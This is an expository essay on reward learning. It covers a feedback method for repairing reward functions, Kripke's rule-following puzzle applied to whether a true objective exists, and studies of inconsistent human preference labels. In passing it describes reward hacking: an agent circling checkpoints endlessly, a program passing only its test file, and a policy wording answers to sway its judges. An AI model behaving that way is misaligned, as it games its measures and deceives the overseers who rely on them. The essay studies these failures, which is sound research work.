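*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a more successful kind of correction. It begins with a reward function that a person has written down, such as points for passing checkpoints in a race. An agent trained on this reward may circle through the same checkpoints for ever instead of finishing. The method then repeats four steps:

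1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Collect examples of its behaviour, and of the behaviour of a safe reference policy.
3. Ask which of two examples is better, one from each policy.
4. Fit a correction that is added to the original reward, and start again.

If the reward gives 10 for circling and 6 for finishing, but the judge prefers finishing, the correction could either raise the 6 or lower the 10. The comparison alone doesn't determine which. The method favours lowering the 10, because the errors that optimisers exploit are mostly overestimates. It also keeps the correction close to zero wherever the original reward already ranked a pair correctly. Both preferences weaken over time, in case the assumptions behind them are wrong.

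On a set of tasks known for reward hacking, the method matched or outperformed the alternatives tested and needed substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch. One would expect this if a few wrong entries cause most of the regret, because the search finds those entries and focuses the comparisons on them.

A theorem also covers a variant of the method that sometimes explores more widely. If the problem has finitely many states and actions, and the true total reward is a weighted sum of known features, the variant's cumulative regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If it grew with the square root of the number of rounds, for example, cumulative regret would rise tenfold between round 100 and round 10,000, while average regret per round would fall to a tenth. So in this setting, continued feedback does overcome the optimiser's search, even though the data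 are finite at every stage.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the features are known, because then only the weights have to be learned, and 20 exact labels can determine 20 weights. The experiments use neural networks and do not rely on this assumption, which makes them more relevant to large systems. But the researchers simulated the judgements by applying the Bradley–Terry formula to a true reward that they had specified. The simulated judge could make random errors, but even very strange behaviour could not mislead it systematically.

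## Whether there is a true objective to be learned

The simulated judges in that experiment answered according to a true reward that the researchers had written down. Every theorem on error-region risk similarly assumes that a true label c(z) exists for every input z within the adversary's reach, including inputs that nobody has considered. Defining regret likewise requires a true reward r* for every answer a policy might give. A function on bit strings has a value for every input by definition, but it is less obvious that people's intentions do.

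### Plus and quus

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued in 1982 that a finite record of use cannot fix even a very simple intention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out the puzzle. Suppose a person who has only ever added numbers below 57 is asked for 68 + 57 and answers 125. A sceptic objects that the person has always used "plus" to mean another function, "quus", which gives the sum if both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Every sum the person has done fits quus as well as plus. The sceptic claims that they should answer 5 if they want to go on using the word as before.

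Quus is a deviant extension of plus, much as grue is of green, but Kripke's sceptic concedes far more than Goodman does in his riddle. The speaker may remember every past sum perfectly and inspect everything in their own mind and behaviour. The sceptic then asks which of these facts made it true that they meant plus. A remembered instruction to "count both heaps together" does not help, because "count" could have a quus-like meaning too. Kripke considers mental images, the simplicity of the hypothesis, dispositions and several other candidates, and rejects them all. If he is right, no fact, hidden or otherwise, made it true that the speaker meant plus.

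Kripke himself called the conclusion that nobody means anything by any word "insane and intolerable". The argument for it also applies to "plus" and "yes" as much as to "helpful", so it is not a particular objection to reward data. Anyone who accepted it in full would have to accept that theorems about robust learning are meaningless too.

### An unknown label and a missing one

In the problem with 20 inputs, a thirteenth label halves the number of functions that fit. This is true whether the judge is reporting a value that the intended function already had at that input or choosing one because it had none. Sample complexity results rest on the assumption that one function was correct before any labels were given.

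*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) similarly separates the epistemic problem of finding out what people want from the normative problem of deciding what the target should be. It adds a dynamic problem, which arises when the target changes. More data help with the epistemic problem, but the normative problem requires a decision, and calling that decision "data" does not solve it.

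The distinction changes what the impossibility theorems mean. In the example of two rules that copy the first and second bits of a string, every learner has an average robust risk of at least 1/2 when a coin toss picks the true rule. Suppose instead that no coin toss picks a true rule, and people's intentions cover only strings whose first two bits are equal. The theorem then doesn't determine which way of counting errors is right. If an error counts only where the learner contradicts both rules, a learner that copies the first bit has a risk of 0, because it never contradicts the first rule. If an error counts wherever the learner contradicts either rule, every learner has a risk of 1, because one flip can always produce a string on which the rules disagree.

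This is only a limited defence of learned rewards, because many of their failures do not involve a missing fact. When people see a racing agent circle through the same checkpoints for ever, or a sorting program that works only on the test file, they agree at once that they did not want this, because they are applying a standard they already had to a new case.

Learning theory can represent gaps with partial concepts, which label each input +1, −1 or ⋆, where ⋆ means undefined. Zou (2026), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of Agnostic PAC Learning for Partial Concept Classes*, proves that on the order of (d + ln(1/δ))/ε² examples are enough to do nearly as well as the best partial concept in a class of VC dimension d. Ordinary concepts need the same order of examples. But someone has to choose the class, and so the possible gaps, in advance, and the labels in the sample are still all +1 or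 −1.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) use Kripke's puzzle to interpret the failures of language models. They report that models add almost perfectly at the lengths they saw in training, but that accuracy collapses on longer numbers. Six remedies from the literature did not remove the collapse, though many of them helped. The authors conclude that success on a finite test, even one with unfamiliar inputs, does not establish that a model has acquired a rule. That conclusion about testing is sound, but the results don't show that there was no fact about what to learn. Each sum in these experiments has a correct answer, so the results show that the models learned something other than addition.

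*What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) describes a network that sorts cats from dogs and whose behavior fits a rule about ears and a rule about pupils equally well. A further test can decide between the rules, because the network's weights fix its output for a picture with pointed ears and round pupils. The learned function h has a definite value at every input, so the doubt is only about c.

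### Dispositions, and judges who err

Philosophers have proposed several things that might make plus the intended function, and each has a rough counterpart in learning theory. These counterparts help a learner find a function, but they don't explain why that function was the one intended, which a reply to Kripke has to do.

One proposal is that people mean plus because of how they would answer addition questions if asked. In learning theory, the counterpart is an oracle that answers membership queries. A single query about 68 + 57 would distinguish plus from quus.

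Kripke objects, first, that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, and the sceptic can redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers. Simon Blackburn replied that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri although nobody could get it there intact, so a person may likewise be disposed to add numbers they can't actually add. Paul Boghossian answered that the glass could break there without being a different kind of object, while a person might need a brain the size of the universe to take in the numbers. His answer seems right, and it also applies to a judge who cannot read a million-line program. That judge has no disposition to rate the program on its merits, and what they would say if they could read it is what a different judge would say.

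Kripke's second objection concerns error. Smith always forgets to carry, and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith is wrong. But if Smith's dispositions determine what Smith means, then Smith means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct.

The same holds for people who label answers. If the intended reward is whatever they are disposed to choose, they cannot be systematically wrong. Suppose they choose confident false claims every time. A reward model that gives such claims high reward then has no error, and a policy that produces them has no regret. The earlier bound for a learner that receives f false corrections would also be meaningless, because corrections can be false only if there is a truth independent of them. *Learning Normativity*, a research agenda for AI alignment, therefore treats approval as plentiful evidence about what is right but not as a gold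 standard, and holds that a learner cannot acquire norms just by copying what people do.

One natural repair counts only the answers people give under good conditions. Jared Warren proposes that Jones means addition if she reliably gives the sum when she is sober, rested and thinking clearly. Critics reply that a clear-headed Jones could still mean some quus-like function and be answering wrongly, and that only a condition that mentions addition would exclude this. This is a serious problem for a philosopher who wants to explain meaning without presupposing it. A developer is not trying to explain meaning, and can use an ordinary understanding of "accurate" to decide that judges need more time or access to sources. However, conditions that make judges reliable on familiar answers may not make them reliable on the answers that a strong search finds.

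Kripke's third objection is that a person's dispositions determine only what they will say, while meaning determines what they should say. Philosophers still dispute whether meaning is normative in this sense.

### Natural functions and shared practice

David Lewis held that some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that a word refers to the most natural candidate that fits its use. Quus is "worse by a disjunction" than plus because it treats small and large numbers differently. In machine learning, the counterpart of naturalness is inductive bias, a learner's preference among the functions that fit its data.

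*Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) shows how much a bias can achieve for functions on lists. The bias is the condition that deleting certain items before applying the function gives the same result as deleting them afterwards. Reversing a list meets this condition, but a quus-like function that reverses lists of up to 57 items and leaves longer ones unchanged does not. Given 58 different items, it returns them in their original order, but if we delete one item first, it reverses the rest. If a function meets the condition and only reorders different items, its results on pairs determine its results on lists of every length, because deleting all but two items shows which of the two comes first.

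Such a bias helps only if the intended function has the symmetry. Lewis needs more, since he claims that naturalness is part of what makes "plus" mean plus. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that covers both physical properties and mathematical functions. For rewards, the intended function may also be complex. Arbital's *Natural language understanding of "right" will yield normativity* includes the argument that categories with value-laden boundaries are complex, and *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes human values as messy, contextual and apparently irreducible to simple principles. If so, "what the judges will approve" may be a more natural function than "what is good for the user", and Lewis's principle would then select the wrong objective.

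Kripke conceded that there is no fact of the kind the sceptic wants. He held instead that people may say someone means plus when that person's answers agree with the community's often enough and are not bizarrely wrong. Labels aggregated over many judges are the obvious counterpart to the community's answers, but Barman and colleagues point out that members of a community continue to correct a speaker, while a benchmark is a fixed record of judgements on fixed cases. Continued labelling of a policy's new outputs is therefore the closer match. Pettit (2023), in *A Pragmatic Genealogy of Rule-Following*, also relies on practice, but he uses joint action, teaching and learning to explain how people come to track a property that they cannot define.

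Critics argue that Kripke's answer undermines itself, because it denies that there are facts about following rules and then relies on whether speakers comply with a norm of agreement. Agreement can also be shallow, since two people may both ask for a "fair" answer and apply different criteria, as *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) observes. Longer guidelines may not remove the difference, because any rule for interpreting them needs interpreting too, which is the main argument of *Morality, Machines and the Interpretation Problem* (2021).

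John McDowell rejects the assumption behind that regress, which is that understanding a rule requires interpreting it. Philosophers who agree with him usually hold that facts about meaning are real but cannot be explained in more basic terms. Kripke found this desperate, because the state of meaning something remains mysterious. The formal counterpart of this view is to write c for the true function without explaining what makes it the true one, as every theorem on error-region risk does.

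### Scoring against labels

Agnostic learning avoids the question of a true function. The learner receives pairs (x, y) from a single distribution P over inputs and labels. No fixed function need have produced the labels, as *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (2026) states the target, which is to find an h with

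Pr[h(x) ≠ y] ≤ opt + ε

where opt is the lowest error that any function in the class achieves. If judges split seven to three on every input, opt is at least 0.3. A learner that always predicts the majority verdict has an error of 0.3, and no learner can do better.

As with finite classes, learning takes many more examples when every function in the class makes some errors. The increase is smaller when opt, the lowest error rate of any function in the class, is small. *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (2026) constructs a learner with the best possible rate at every value of opt.

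Agnostic learning extends to corrupted-input risk, because the original input's label y is also used for its altered versions. Montasser and colleagues, and Hanneke and Shaeiri, proved their non-realisable results in this setting. Agnostic learning does not extend to error-region risk, which needs a label for the altered input z itself. P determines how judges label only the inputs it can produce, so if z is not among them, the probability of each label given z is undefined. Agnostic learning therefore provides no label for a new kind of answer and no standard to score against.

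Even for familiar inputs, reward data do not settle whether an unusual label is a mistake. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) distinguishes two ways to measure error when an adversary has altered a share η of the labels: comparing the learned function with the labels as they stand, or with the original function. If η is 10 per cent, the function in the class that best fits the labels disagrees with about 10 per cent of them, but it can disagree with the original function on as many as 20 per cent of inputs if the labels it disagrees with are not the altered ones. The paper gives a learner whose error against the original function is at most η + ε, but its predictions are randomised and it needs on the order of d/ε⁴ examples, up to logarithmic factors. A developer has to decide which error matters, and this depends on whether the minority of judges were wrong or wanted something else.

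### Judges who disagree with others and with themselves

Suppose 70 per cent of judgements favour answer A over answer B, and A always appeared first. At least three situations would produce this result.

| Situation | Labels for A | Same judge agrees on a repeat | Labels for A if B appears first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven judges in ten always prefer A | 70% | 100% | 70% |
| Every judge picks A seven times in ten | 70% | 58% | 70% |
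| No judge has a view, and 70% of choices go to the first answer | 70% | 58% | 30% |

An agnostic learner receives only the first column of figures. The Bradley–Terry formula gives A a reward 0.85 higher than B's in all three rows. More labels of the same kind would never distinguish the rows, but repeated and reordered questions would.

Developers seldom ask people to judge the same pair of answers twice, but a few recent studies have. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs again after three days and preferred the same answer in 68 per cent of 75 comparisons. Judges who picked their usual favourite 80 per cent of the time would also agree with themselves 68 per cent of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). With so few comparisons, the true rate could easily be ten points higher or lower.

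Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two larger data sets with ratings from 0 to 100. In PRISM, the same person's ratings of nearly identical exchanges differed by 15 points or more in 136 of 683 cases (20 per cent). One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, 16.7 per cent of paired ratings differed by more than 30 points even though the two requests meant the same thing, but this figure comes from only three pairs of requests.

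They attribute many of these reversals to non-attitudes, a survey research term for answers people give without holding any opinion. In other cases, people seem to form a preference on the spot from whatever the question brings to mind. This doubt is more modest than Kripke's, but it matters more for reward learning because it applies only to some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people often have stable preferences between clearly better and clearly worse answers.

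The instability also affects the majority verdict. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent annotators from PluriHarms, the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful changed for 18.6 per cent of requests. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half, but they weren't necessarily right. Someone who rated every request at 100 would be perfectly consistent, so part of the link between consistency and strictness may come from the scale. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering produces better reward models.

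Stable disagreement calls for different treatment. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reviews evidence that it can reflect ambiguous questions or differing values, which a pooled reward conceals. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) removes logically inconsistent labels as errors but keeps differences of judgement, and predicts a distribution of quality ratings instead of a single score. This method still relies on each judge being able to place the answer on one scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that some values may be incommensurable. If two answers are incommensurable, neither is better, and slightly improving one need not make it better than the other. Numerical rewards can't represent this, because two answers must have equal rewards if neither is better, and any increase to one would then break the tie.

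The theorems also assume that an adversary can choose the input z but cannot change its true label. This assumption fails when people form their preferences while answering, because a policy that learns to word its answers to influence people can change their verdict. In such cases, neither the policy's error nor its regret is well defined unless somebody specifies which wording and which occasion count.
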